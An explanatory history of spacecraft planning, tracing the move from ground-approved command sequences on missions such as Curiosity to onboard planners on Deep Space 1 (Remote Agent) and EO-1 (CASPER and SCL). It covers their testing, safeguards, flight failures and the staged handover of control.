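# How spacecraft planning moved from ground-approved plans to plans made onboard

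## How ground teams approve a spacecraft plan, and what can move onboard

Spacecraft planning means deciding which activities a spacecraft will carry out, in what order and when. For most of the history of spaceflight, people on Earth did this. They wrote a timed list of activities, checked it and accepted it, making it a ground-approved plan. They then sent it up as a sequence, a stored series of commands that the onboard computer issues at set times on its clock. Since 1999, a few missions have let onboard software build or revise the schedule, so the spacecraft runs an onboard-generated plan that nobody on Earth has seen. Delegation, the transfer of planning decisions from ground staff to onboard software, has so far always been partial. For example, a mission can let software choose when an observation starts while people still choose what to observe.

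How far ahead ground teams plan depends on the mission. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) gives Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, as an example of planning far ahead. Its team planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission, drafted the commands two years before, and began refining each sequence about 20 weeks before it ran. A Mars rover needs a new plan almost daily, because each day's work depends on what its cameras showed the day before.

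### A planning day for a Mars rover

The planning routine for Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2012, is unusually well documented. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) follows it meeting by meeting at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that runs the rovers.

The team starts with goals, keeping a long-term plan that covers weeks or months and drawing from it a look-ahead plan for about a week. The look-ahead plan outlines each sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes), with its main objective, its radio contacts, and guidelines on how much energy, time and data the rover may use. On the day itself, engineers report on the rover's health from the latest data, and scientists describe what they want the rover to do.

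The two groups then work separately on their parts of the plan, and one person merges the parts into a single timeline. At a joint meeting, the team checks this timeline against resource models, which predict how long each activity will last and how much energy and data storage it will use. If the total is too high, they shorten or remove activities. At another meeting, the team reviews the changes and formally approves the list of activities.

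The team writes the plan's commands only at this point. They include a master sequence, which starts the other sequences in a fixed order at fixed times. Each group validates its own commands. An integration engineer then combines them, simulates the whole load, and checks it against the flight rules, partly by hand and partly with software. Flight rules are written operating limits that commands must respect. For example, a rule might forbid turning the camera mast before its motors are warm. The team decides how to handle each flight-rule issue, then approves the load for transmission at the Command Approval Meeting, the last meeting of the day.

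Other missions collect approval as signatures. Tech Briefs describes a browser-based tool called ULSGEN that sends a summary of the uplink (the transmission to the spacecraft) to mission managers and to the spacecraft, science and instrument teams, among others. If one reviewer disapproves, the uplink manager must address the objection and start the approval round again.

Curiosity receives its command sequence in the Martian morning and runs it. Three to five times a sol, a relay orbiter passes over and carries data back to Earth, including telemetry, the measurements and event logs that show the state of the vehicle. According to Castano and colleagues, operators use telemetry to confirm that the sequence ran correctly, check compliance with flight rules, and assess the spacecraft's health for the next planning cycle. Checking the sequence is fairly simple because its timing fixes what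 should have happened and when. If the measurements match the prediction, operators have good reason to think that all went well.

### What approval prevents

The most obvious danger is an unsafe command. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes how a sequence can cut a spacecraft off from Earth by accidentally switching off a radio, or starve its computers of power by turning on too many components at once. Spacecraft have automatic defences against some of these outcomes, but Morgan notes that designers usually do not have to protect against operator error, so preventing it depends mostly on the checks before uplink. NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an online introduction to spaceflight, describes commands sent on the spur of the moment as riskier than planned sequences, which have been debated, tested and simulated. A controller sending a command on the spur of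 the moment may pick a file with a similar name or make a typing error.

Approval also reveals conflicts between teams while there is still time to settle them. During one of the Curiosity campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, at a rock formation called Pahrump Hills, the planners found that the geologists' work interfered with high-priority observations of a passing comet. They postponed the geology, losing three of 19 sols.

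The protection is weaker against a wrong model. If the plan and the simulation use the same wrong heating time, for example, the plan will pass. People's memory of how earlier activities went helps here, as does their habit of adding margin.

### What approval costs

One drawback of planning on the ground is delay. When the rover's end-of-day data reaches Earth too late for the next planning shift, the team has to plan several sols at once without knowing where a drive has ended. JPL calls these restricted sols. At Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in a restricted period, and on five of the 19 sols the rover did little for the campaign because the team had not yet seen data from its new position.

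Staff time also limits how much a ground team can write into a plan. At the start of Curiosity's mission, one planning cycle took 16 hours over two shifts. Experience and better tools cut this to 9.5 hours in a single shift, which is still a day's work for a large team. The rover's computer had about 15 percent less running time in three-sol plans than in single-sol plans, which Gaines and colleagues attribute mostly to the limited hours in the shift.

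Ground teams also add margin to a plan because they don't know exactly how long a camera will take to focus, how fast an image will compress, or how cold a motor will be at ten in the morning. They reserve extra time after each block of activity, and more time after that to shut down anything still running. The rover waits through all of it even when the work finishes early. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) puts the average under-run on Curiosity at 28 percent. That figure comes from engineers who were looking for ways to make rovers more productive, and the underlying study covered three campaigns and no drilling. Even so, a plan that has to be safe for every plausible duration will waste time on an ordinary day.

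Onboard software that adjusts start times can recover time set aside as margin, but it doesn't help a rover that has arrived somewhere new and is waiting for targets. That wait gets shorter only if the software may also choose what to look at.

### The software involved

A planner is software that chooses activities and sets their times to meet goals within resource limits and rules. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner as working from a model of actions, states and resources. Software that only sets the times of activities people have already chosen is usually called a scheduler. Most planners run on the ground, where they help people write the plan.

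An executive carries out the plan, issuing commands and reacting to what happens. Spacecraft operations need plan execution wherever the plan comes from (Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues, 2006, *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)*). The simplest executives do little more than issue stored commands at stored times. On NASA's Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite, the planner produced a schedule of activities, and a separate program turned each activity into individual commands while monitoring the telemetry (Tran, Chien and colleagues, *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*).

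Fault protection is independent onboard software that detects dangerous states and responds to them. When a measurement passes a preset threshold, often for several readings in a row, a monitor requests a response that engineers wrote in advance. The best-known response is safe mode. In its general form, as Morgan describes it, the spacecraft shuts off everything inessential, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe, switches to an antenna that does not need precise pointing, ends the running sequence, and leaves the diagnosis to people. Another example, from NASA's *Chapter 11*, is the command-loss timer, which counts down from, say, a week and restarts whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft tries its backup equipment in case its receiver has failed.

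Spacecraft were therefore acting on their own long before any of them made their own plans. Fault protection stops activities but doesn't choose the next observation, and it stays in place beneath an onboard planner.

A testbed is a ground copy of the spacecraft, in software, hardware or both, on which engineers try out plans and flight software. Perseverance, the rover that landed in 2021, has several. Parjan and Gaines describe a software-only testbed that runs six times faster than real time, one with two flight-type computers and no motors, and a nearly complete copy of the rover.

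### Handing over one decision at a time

An invented example shows how the planning decisions can be separated. A rover has an energy budget of 400 watt-hours (Wh) between 11:00 and 14:00. Its computer draws 60 watts whenever the rover is awake. Heaters drawing 40 watts must warm the wheel motors before the drive, and the ground team reserves 30 minutes for that.

| Activity | Allowed window | Expected time | Reserved time | Extra power |
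|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00–13:30 | 60 min | 90 min | 120 W |
| Panorama from the new position | 12:00–14:00 | 15 min | 30 min | 20 W |
| Movie of dust devils | 11:00–14:00 | 15 min | 30 min | 20 W |

If every activity takes its full reserved time, the plan uses exactly 400 Wh. The ground team schedules the heaters to turn on at 11:00, the drive for 11:30, the panorama for 13:00, the movie for 13:30, and sleep for 14:00. The day turns out warm, so the motors are ready in 15 minutes, and each activity takes its expected time rather than the longer time reserved for it. The rover uses 330 Wh and spends a total of an hour awake but idle after activities finish early. The people who approved the plan knew every start time in advance.

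*Starting earlier or later.* Suppose software may now move the start times but has to keep the order, the heater times and the time the rover goes to sleep. The drive starts at 11:15 and the movie ends at 12:45. The rover still uses 330 Wh, because the computer stays on until 14:00 either way, but the plan can now absorb a longer drive. A drive that needed 95 minutes would have hit the 13:00 cut-off under the fixed plan, but with the earlier start it ends at 12:50. The ground has seen the activities, their order and their windows beforehand, but not their exact times.

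*Sleeping and heating.* If the software is also allowed to turn off the heaters once the motors are warm, and to put the rover to sleep when the work is done, the same day takes 245 Wh. The rover is asleep by 12:45, and the remaining 85 Wh stay in the battery. Operators no longer know in advance when the computer will be on, so they have to list the radio contacts as times when the rover must be awake.

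*Reordering.* On a cold day the motors need 45 minutes of heating. If the movie has to come last and the drive uses all its reserved time, the movie would end at 14:15, past its window, and total energy use would reach 425 Wh. Software that may change the order can run the movie during heating, which lowers the worst case to 395 Wh and moves the finish to 13:45. But the movie then shows the location before the drive. If the scientists wanted the new location, someone had to write "after the drive" as a condition, which was unnecessary when the order was fixed. The ground team has seen the conditions, but the software will not enforce any that the team forgot to write.

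The software can also drop optional activities and add them back. On another day the battery is low and the budget is 360 Wh. Heating, the drive and the panorama would use all of it if they ran for their full reserved times, so the software leaves out the movie, which operators have marked as optional. At 12:30 the drive finishes half an hour early, which frees 90 Wh, and the software puts the movie back. Operators have seen every activity that might run, but they don't know in advance which ones will.

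*Choosing new targets.* Image-analysis software searches the panorama for layered rock, finds some, and requests a close-up that the ground team had not planned. The team has approved a type of observation, a rule for picking targets, and a limit on time and energy, but it has not seen the rock.

A mission can grant these freedoms in a different order. For example, it could let software pick targets but keep every start time fixed. At any level, operators can also keep the fixed 11:30 plan ready in case they need to return to ground-timed operation.

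Each step changes how people check the result afterwards. Castano and colleagues observe that with a planner onboard, a small difference in the spacecraft's state can produce a very different run that is still correct, so a mismatch with the predicted timeline is no longer a sign of trouble. A planner can also schedule around a weakening battery, and operators who check only whether the work got done would miss the problem.

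NASA's Deep Space 1 was the first mission to try onboard planning in deep space, for two days in 1999. EO-1 made its first onboard plans in 2004 and used its planner routinely until 2017. Meanwhile, Mars rover teams turned down some proposals for onboard planning but accepted narrower kinds of autonomy. Small satellites such as IPEX and ASTERIA let engineers test autonomy with less at stake. In October 2023, Perseverance's operators handed the rover's schedule to its onboard planner.

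## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: two days of onboard planning in 1999

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies in flight, including an ion engine, a camera-based navigation system and a software package called Remote Agent. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had built Remote Agent to run a spacecraft from goals instead of timed commands. On 17 May 1999 it became the first AI-based planner that NASA had run on a spacecraft's flight processor, according to *Planning in Interplanetary Space* by Jónsson, Morris and colleagues.

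### From goals to a plan

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three main parts: a planner, an executive, and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. Operators on the ground wrote the goals and stored them onboard in a file. For the flight experiment, Remote Agent had only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

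The planner worked backwards from each goal. Working out the orbit requires pictures of asteroids whose positions are known, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids and added an activity to photograph them. It also added a turn to point the camera at the asteroid, and got the length of the turn from the attitude control software. Its model of the spacecraft included flight rules, such as no pictures while the engine was thrusting and no turns during a radio contact. When two choices conflicted, the planner undid the latest one and tried another, which programmers call backtracking. The flight computer took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, which had 15 to 25 activities for the executive to run.

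The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them, and checked that they had worked. Plans left some slack by giving ranges for start and end times. Livingstone compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components and looked for the most likely set of failures that would explain the readings. If the camera failed to switch on, for instance, Livingstone might recommend sending the command again. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan and put the spacecraft into a standby state, and the planner made a new plan that worked around the broken part.

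Remote Agent could therefore choose the activities, their order and their times, and revise all three after a fault. People still chose the goals and wrote the rules. They could bypass the planner by sending the executive a ready-made plan or individual commands.

### What the project allowed

Remote Agent was originally meant to be part of Deep Space 1's main flight software. In March 1997 the mission's managers and engineers overhauled that software and adopted the code from Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander. Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days during the quiet cruise between encounters. Its team was also told to minimize contact with the flight team, and the two groups had little contact until February 1999, three months before the experiment.

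Remote Agent controlled only the ion engine, the camera, the direction the spacecraft pointed and a few power switches. Every turn had to keep the solar panels facing the Sun.

A small program in the regular flight software started Remote Agent and carried all messages between it and the rest of the spacecraft. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut Remote Agent off. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) says this did much to convince the project that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft. The team set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the regular fault protection, so Remote Agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it off and deal with the fault itself.

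The team wrote four scenarios in all.

| Scenario | Where the plan was made | Ion-engine thrust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | On the ground | None | Dropped in May 1999 for lack of time |
| 6 days | Onboard | About 4 days | Replaced in March 1999 |
| 2 days | Onboard | About 12 hours | Flown from 17 May, stopped early |
| 6 hours | Onboard | Start-up not completed | Flown on 21 May |

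A two-day scenario replaced the six-day one because the project imposed new limits. Too much thrust might have put the spacecraft off course for an asteroid flyby in July, and engineers worried about temperature changes if the camera kept switching off. The team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, so Remote Agent could not turn the camera off during the experiment.

### Testing in place of approval

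Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) point out in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that nobody could step in after the planner finished a plan and before the plan ran. The testers therefore had to look for cases where the planner produced a wrong plan or no plan at all.

The Remote Agent team could not test everything on realistic hardware. On one of the best testbeds, it ran ten tests in four weeks. The team ran most cases on less realistic simulators, some of which ran many times faster than real time, and kept the realistic testbeds for the expected scenario and for safety checks. It ran 269 tests on the planner alone for each of six software releases. These were variations on the expected scenario, chosen so that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one test. The EO-1 team later adopted this method to reduce its number of test cases.

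Testing pairs of values missed problems that depended on three values at once. One arose only for particular combinations of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The two-day scenario had less slack than the six-day one, so the planner had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan.

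By then it was too late to redo all the tests, so the team concentrated on whether the planner could produce a new plan whenever a fault might force it to. A fault could come at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Team members worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail for about 0.5 percent of start times. They wrote a procedure for handling such failures instead of trying to eliminate them.

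From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix required retesting, and the time left for that was shrinking, so the board often preferred to keep a known bug and adjust the scenario to avoid it. The team also held two rehearsals with mission controllers, and the second covered the entire two-day scenario.

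Havelund, Lowry and colleagues note in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that, as an experiment, Remote Agent did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. This was presumably acceptable because it ran only briefly and could be turned off with a single command.

### The week of 17 May

The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May for the Remote Agent experiment. On 6 May a fault sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the flyby. With one week left, it agreed to skip the 12-hour scenario, in which Remote Agent would have started with a plan made on the ground. Bernard and colleagues take this as strong evidence of the project's confidence, though the shortage of time would explain the decision about as well.

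On Monday 17 May, at 11:04 Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that the two-day scenario had begun. As the planner worked on its first plan, the team saw on a graph of its search that it was backtracking much more than it had on a testbed the day before, under conditions everyone believed were identical. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the testbed had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this in the planner's favour, but admit that their discomfort at the mismatch resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomy.

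Remote Agent then ran into the simulated camera fault and replaced its plan. It turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took the pictures and started the ion engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning controllers noticed that the engine had not been commanded to stop, because they knew the command should have come by then. Telemetry showed that the plan had stalled while the rest of Remote Agent was still running. Fault protection had not stepped in, probably because the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Controllers used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the experiment. The team estimated that the experiment had met 70 percent of its objectives.

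By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two of the executive's threads (tasks that run side by side on one computer) were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. It could occur only if the threads happened to reach certain steps in a particular order, and it had never occurred in thousands of chances on the ground.

The team wrote a fix that day. Overnight, in about ten hours, it also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it together with the fix. On Wednesday the project accepted the new scenario but rejected the fix because it had not been tested enough, whereas the unfixed software had a long test record. The team prepared a procedure in case the deadlock came back. The project judged a repeat very unlikely, but it based that judgment on the same testbeds that had failed to show the bug, which had appeared within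 a day in flight.

The six-hour scenario ran on Friday without a deadlock. When Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine, however, a message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost. The executive stopped the start-up, and from then on Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the rest of the scenario ran. When the team wrote its 2000 report, it still did not know why the message was lost. Remote Agent handled the simulated faults correctly. According to McHale, a journalist, it diagnosed a failed sensor rather than a fault in the device the sensor was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck off. The team declared all its objectives met.

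### The error found two years earlier

Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997. They used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. It took them about 12 person-weeks to turn some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. Checking the model took seconds and revealed five errors.

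One of them was in a task that watched for changes in the spacecraft's state. Before going to sleep, the task checked a counter for new changes. If a change arrived after that check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the going to sleep in a critical section, a single step that no other task could interrupt. The code that ran the plan was also missing a critical section. One thread missed a signal and went to sleep, while the other waited for a signal that only the sleeping thread could send.

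The 1997 study was a trial of the checking method and covered only part of the executive. The programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended, so the checkers didn't overlook this bug, but what they had learned did not carry over into the new code.

After the deadlock, the same group spent a weekend trying to find the bug without being told where it was. Some picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and the others modelled those lines and used the model checker to show the deadlock by Sunday. The test was not fully blind, because members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, they found in a weekend a bug that more than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed. Bernard and colleagues concede that their tests had concentrated on the spacecraft model, and much less on the general-purpose code underneath.

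### What the flight could show, and why the mission did not keep the planner

Accounts differ on how long Remote Agent was in control. NASA's page for its Software of the Year award, which Remote Agent shared in 1999, gives two days for the first run. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) gives four, roughly the span from Monday to Friday. Based on the times in the team's own reports, plans ran for at most 20 hours before controllers saw the stall, and for about six hours on Friday.

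The flight showed that a planner could work on a slow flight computer, that it could replan after a fault, and that people could take back control of the spacecraft when something went wrong. The planner performed well, and both failures occurred while Remote Agent was carrying out its plans. But a day or so of running is very little evidence of reliability over months. The test faults were false sensor readings that the team had chosen in advance, and the goals did not require Remote Agent to decide what was scientifically interesting. The flight also could not show savings in staff, because the Remote Agent team monitored it around the clock. Remote Agent met all its objectives, but these were abilities such as making a plan onboard or replanning after a failure, and none required it to keep running for any length of time.

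The project had decided in 1997 that Remote Agent would be a short experiment, so the deadlock was not why the mission stopped using it. Bernard and colleagues give little explanation for that decision, but their lessons include several reasons why keeping the planner in 1999 would have been hard. The planner covered only part of the spacecraft. It was too slow for situations that needed a new plan within seconds or a few minutes, which would have been a handicap in a flyby. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write the file of goals, and the team could not keep the planner's model up to date with late changes to the spacecraft because every change required another round of tests.

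## EO-1: tests and first onboard plans, 2003 to May 2004

EO-1 photographed the Earth from an orbit 705 km up. NASA launched it in November 2000 to test new imaging instruments, and by January 2002 it had met its original goals. Its managers therefore had less to lose than those of Deep Space 1, which still had an asteroid to reach when it ran Remote Agent. They still had reasons for caution, because the satellite had cost over $100 million and customers were paying $1,000 or more for an image.

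Engineers at JPL first designed the planning software for Techsat-21, an Air Force mission. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* that they adapted it for EO-1 after Techsat-21 was cancelled. They kept the planner and the executive but had to replace much of the image analysis, because Techsat-21 would have carried a radar and EO-1 carried cameras. The package became the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE).

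Before ASE, people chose EO-1's targets 7 to 14 days ahead, and the operations team turned the choices into a detailed command sequence. According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, ASE was meant to cut the time needed to react to an event such as an eruption from several days to several hours.

### From an image to a new plan

The cycle began with an image from Hyperion, an instrument that splits light into 220 narrow bands. ASE copied 12 of those bands from the satellite's data recorder into working memory, a step called band stripping. Image-analysis programs then classified the pixels, mostly by simple thresholds. One counted hot pixels, which might be fresh lava. Another separated snow, water, ice and land, and the share of ice on a lake could show whether it was freezing. A third looked for cloud.

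If the result passed a threshold that scientists had set, the analysis software created a goal, such as taking a second image of the same volcano. The goal went to the onboard planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning).

CASPER added a new goal to its existing plan, even if this violated constraints, and then repaired the violations, called conflicts, one at a time. Tran and colleagues give the example of new observations that need more storage than the recorder has. CASPER could try to resolve this by adding an activity that freed storage, removing an observation, or moving one to another time. To move one, it selected an observation and found a start time that resolved the conflict. After each repair, it checked the plan again and took up the next conflict, including any the repair had caused, until none remained.

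This method is called iterative repair. Remote Agent had built each plan from its goals and backtracked when it got stuck. To save memory, Tran and colleagues removed CASPER's code for backtracking and for improving a plan that already worked, so the flight version stopped at the first plan without conflicts. CASPER could repair a plan by removing activities, including observations that people had requested.

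EO-1's processors were slow, and ASE could use only about half the capacity of one of them, so planning took tens of minutes. The team kept the model simple, with only a handful of resources for CASPER to track. Memory was a tighter limit, because a normal week had about 100 observations, each made up of 78 activities, far more than CASPER could hold in full detail. The team's design had CASPER plan the week in outline and only the next day in detail, but the version that flew in early 2004 did not yet do this.

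CASPER passed its activities to the executive, a commercial program called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language). SCL turned each activity into individual commands, sent them at the right moments and kept a database of the satellite's current state. CASPER monitored that database and repaired the plan when the satellite's state differed from what the model predicted, which happened often. For example, the instruments sometimes ran a few seconds longer than planned and filled more of the recorder than predicted.

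Nobody on the ground would see these repairs before they took effect, so the team arranged to reconstruct them afterwards. CASPER had 248 bytes in each telemetry packet, which the team used to record the conflict it had worked on, the kind of repair it had chosen, the activity it had changed, and any unexpected change in the satellite's state. Engineers could then replay CASPER's decisions on a testbed if they could recreate its starting conditions. The options CASPER had rejected were recorded only in longer log files, which operators had to request.

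### Decisions that stayed on the ground

Ground software, not CASPER, calculated when EO-1 would pass over a target and where the satellite had to point, and operators sent up the results as a table. Operators also managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite. EO-1 had three of these wheels instead of the usual four, which made the calculation too complicated for CASPER's model.

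People also chose the first target, the program that would analyse the picture, and the scene to photograph if the program found something. Operators had to send up the instructions for this second scene before the analysis ran. Scientists wanted to request images from the next five overflights after an eruption, or repeated images until it ended, but NASA JPL gives two reasons why they could not. Overflight predictions made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, which matters when a scene takes eight seconds to record. The people booking ground-station time also could not know whether the satellite would need the later slots.

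ASE therefore decided whether to take the follow-up picture and how to fit it into the schedule, but it chose only among places people had already listed. It had less freedom in choosing targets than the rover in the Mars example, which finds its own rock.

### Where a bad command could be stopped

The team wrote the same safety limits into as many levels of the system as it could. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) shows how this worked for two dangers.

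| Level | An instrument overheats because it stays on too long | An instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows every "on" command soon enough | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Times the instrument and switches it off if it overruns | Does not start a turn while the covers are open |
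| EO-1's flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in safe mode |

SCL checked each command just before sending it, confirming, for example, that the radio was in the right mode and that the battery would keep a safe margin. These checks were useful because the satellite's state could have changed since CASPER planned the activity, possibly hours earlier. The original flight software beneath SCL, including fault protection, treated ASE's commands like commands sent live from the ground and rejected any that would endanger the satellite.

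The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues give the example of the recorder, which can hold 63 files. CASPER's model states how many files a recording will create, and a program uses this to write an SCL check that there is room for them. This saves work and avoids copying errors, but it makes the two levels less independent, because a mistake in the model also ends up in the check. The paper appears to contain such a mistake. Its text says that Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, while the sample model and the SCL script made from it both require the cover to be "closed". This may be only a slip in a printed example, but if it were a real error, SCL would not have caught it.

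A small program called the software bridge connected SCL to the flight software. Operators could use it to start ASE, shut it down, or let it run while blocking all its commands.

ASE also ran on a different computer from the software that flew the satellite. EO-1 had two identical processors. One ran the main flight software, and the other, inside the data recorder known as the WARP, ran ASE. If ASE crashed, it could stop the recorder too, but the main computer would keep flying the satellite. The checks were still necessary because this separation gave no protection against a harmful command that ASE sent successfully.

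### Building and reviewing the model

All of these checks, except those in the original flight software, depended on how well the team understood a satellite that other people had built. The modellers began with reports of past observations, which showed what activities an image required. They took limits from operations documents, such as the rule that Hyperion must not stay on for more than 19 minutes. They also read the list of conditions that triggered fault protection, reasoning that acceptable operations should never trigger it.

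Because EO-1 had been flying for over two years, the team could compare the model with real operations. CASPER planned observations that the satellite had already made, and the modellers compared its commands with those that operators had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The modellers also compared the telemetry that ASE predicted with the real telemetry, and repeated this until the two agreed. Staff from several parts of the operations team reviewed the comparisons.

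Specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems, such as power, navigation and the recorder, then carried out a safety review. They studied the commands that ASE could send and listed what might go wrong. For each hazard, they considered safeguards in operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team built every safeguard that could be built with reasonable effort and scheduled it for testing.

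### Choosing which cases to test

The team described each test case with 38 parameters. Twenty-two gave the satellite's initial state, such as whether a cover was open, and 16 described the week's work, such as when a target came into view. ASE could schedule activities only within set time windows and had no control outside them, so it had to work from whatever state the satellite was in when a window opened.

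Even if each parameter had only two values, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. Each test took about two hours, so testing them one after another would take more than 60 million years.

The team gave each parameter five values. For example, operators expected an image's recording time to be 8 seconds and regarded anything else from 4 to 12 seconds as unusual but acceptable. The values for that parameter were 8 seconds, the limits of 4 and 12 seconds, and an extreme value beyond each limit. Changing one of the 38 parameters at a time and leaving the rest normal takes 4 × 38 + 1 = 153 tests. Faults are easy to trace in these tests because at most one parameter differs from normal.

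Faults can also arise from two unusual values together. The 38 parameters form 703 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 17,575 combinations. Each test sets all 38 parameters, so it covers one combination for each of the 703 pairs. Covering every combination takes more than 25 tests, and the team planned to choose the values with an algorithm that would keep the number under 100. Like Remote Agent's tests, this set could miss a bug that needed three particular values at once.

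Almost all of these cases contained something abnormal, so the team learned little from them about ordinary days. The team added a stochastic set, in which the computer drew each value at random from a bell curve centered on its normal value. For the recording time, about 95 percent of the draws would fall between 4 and 12 seconds. The team could also shift the curves to make abnormal weeks more common. In an environmental set, the simulator changed values while the plan ran, or triggered events that no command had caused.

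The team had two months for testing and expected to spend two-thirds of that time examining results and rerunning old tests. NASA JPL puts the remaining capacity at about 2,400 runs, an upper limit that implies roughly ten computers running day and night. Chien and colleagues write that each new version of the software typically needed 100 full tests on workstations, and several hundred runs by the time the engineers had tracked down every anomaly.

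An automatic checker looked for crashes, broken constraints and goals that CASPER had failed to achieve, but it could check runs only against a simulated satellite. Most runs took place on ordinary workstations, so they tested the model but not the timing. Only three testbeds had the same type of processor as EO-1 and ran its flight software, and they had no instruments or real data recorder. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) call their validation methods informal in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, and the tests did not prove that ASE was safe.

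### One piece at a time

In spring 2003 the team planned to hand over control in four stages. First, SCL would run onboard while the bridge blocked its commands, and operators would inspect those commands on the ground. Next, the satellite would carry out a plan that CASPER had made on the ground. In the third stage, called shadow operations, CASPER and SCL would both run onboard with their commands blocked. In the fourth, originally scheduled to begin in July 2003, the bridge would let the commands through.

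The flight log in NASA JPL's report shows a slower start. EO-1 first ran the cloud detection onboard in March 2003 and SCL in May. In July and August it carried out four plans that the software had made on the ground, including images of fires in Montana. The log has no entry for shadow operations. In September the team sent a harmless command to each subsystem to check that commands from the recorder's processor reached the right place. One instrument rejected its command because a field was set wrongly. The testbed only simulated that instrument, and the simulation did not check the field.

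On 29 October CASPER commanded the satellite for the first time. It opened and closed Hyperion's covers, ran a calibration and sent the data to the ground. On 19 November it tried to take a picture, but the recorder's processor reset partway through. The processor would restart if a flight software task that checked the memory for errors did not run every eight seconds. During the recording, a higher-priority ASE task had blocked that check for too long. Fault protection on the main computer then switched the recorder off, which erased ASE's code and logs.

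The engineers could not reproduce the reset on a testbed but found the cause by reading the code. The EO-1 engineers agreed that the memory check did not need to be critical and changed the original flight software. The separate processor had protected the main computer, which kept running, but the two shared a recorder, and the new software had disrupted a program that had worked for three years.

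### Rehearsal, flight and reset

A signed agreement between the ASE team and its NASA sponsor required the software to pass each of four experiments five times.

The preparations left little to chance. About a week before a flight test, the ASE and EO-1 teams fixed the scenario. They then ran it several times on the testbed and asked four questions about each run:

1. Did CASPER produce a plan without conflicts?
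2. Did the goals that CASPER scheduled fit the starting conditions and the modelled constraints?
3. Did SCL send its commands on time?
4. Was the order of the commands safe?

The team also recorded how many repairs CASPER made, how long each took, and when each subsystem received its commands. The team then compared these figures with the flight telemetry and investigated every difference.

Operators uploaded the ASE code several days before the test. Compression had cut the upload time from an estimated 30 days to about five. In the last hours before the test, EO-1 took pictures from an ordinary timed sequence while CASPER and SCL idled in the background. A few hours before the test image, operators sent CASPER an input file listing the required activities, such as adjusting the reaction wheels, turning to the target, taking the image, turning back, and sending the data down. After the test,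 the recorder's processor restarted with its original software, and the satellite went back to following timed sequences from the ground.

Nobody on the ground approved the plan that ran, but people had written its list of activities and had watched the same software plan the same scenario on the testbed. The first tests therefore checked whether the onboard planning system worked more than how well CASPER could plan in an unfamiliar situation. The reset also prevented an error in CASPER's plan or memory from carrying over into the next day.

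### Twenty passes between January and May 2004

| Experiment | Requirement | Successful tests in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Downlink | Plan and send image data to the ground within a week of the request | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Image | Plan and take an image of a given target within two weeks of the request | The same five tests |
| Data editing | Keep or discard data according to the onboard analysis | 25 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |
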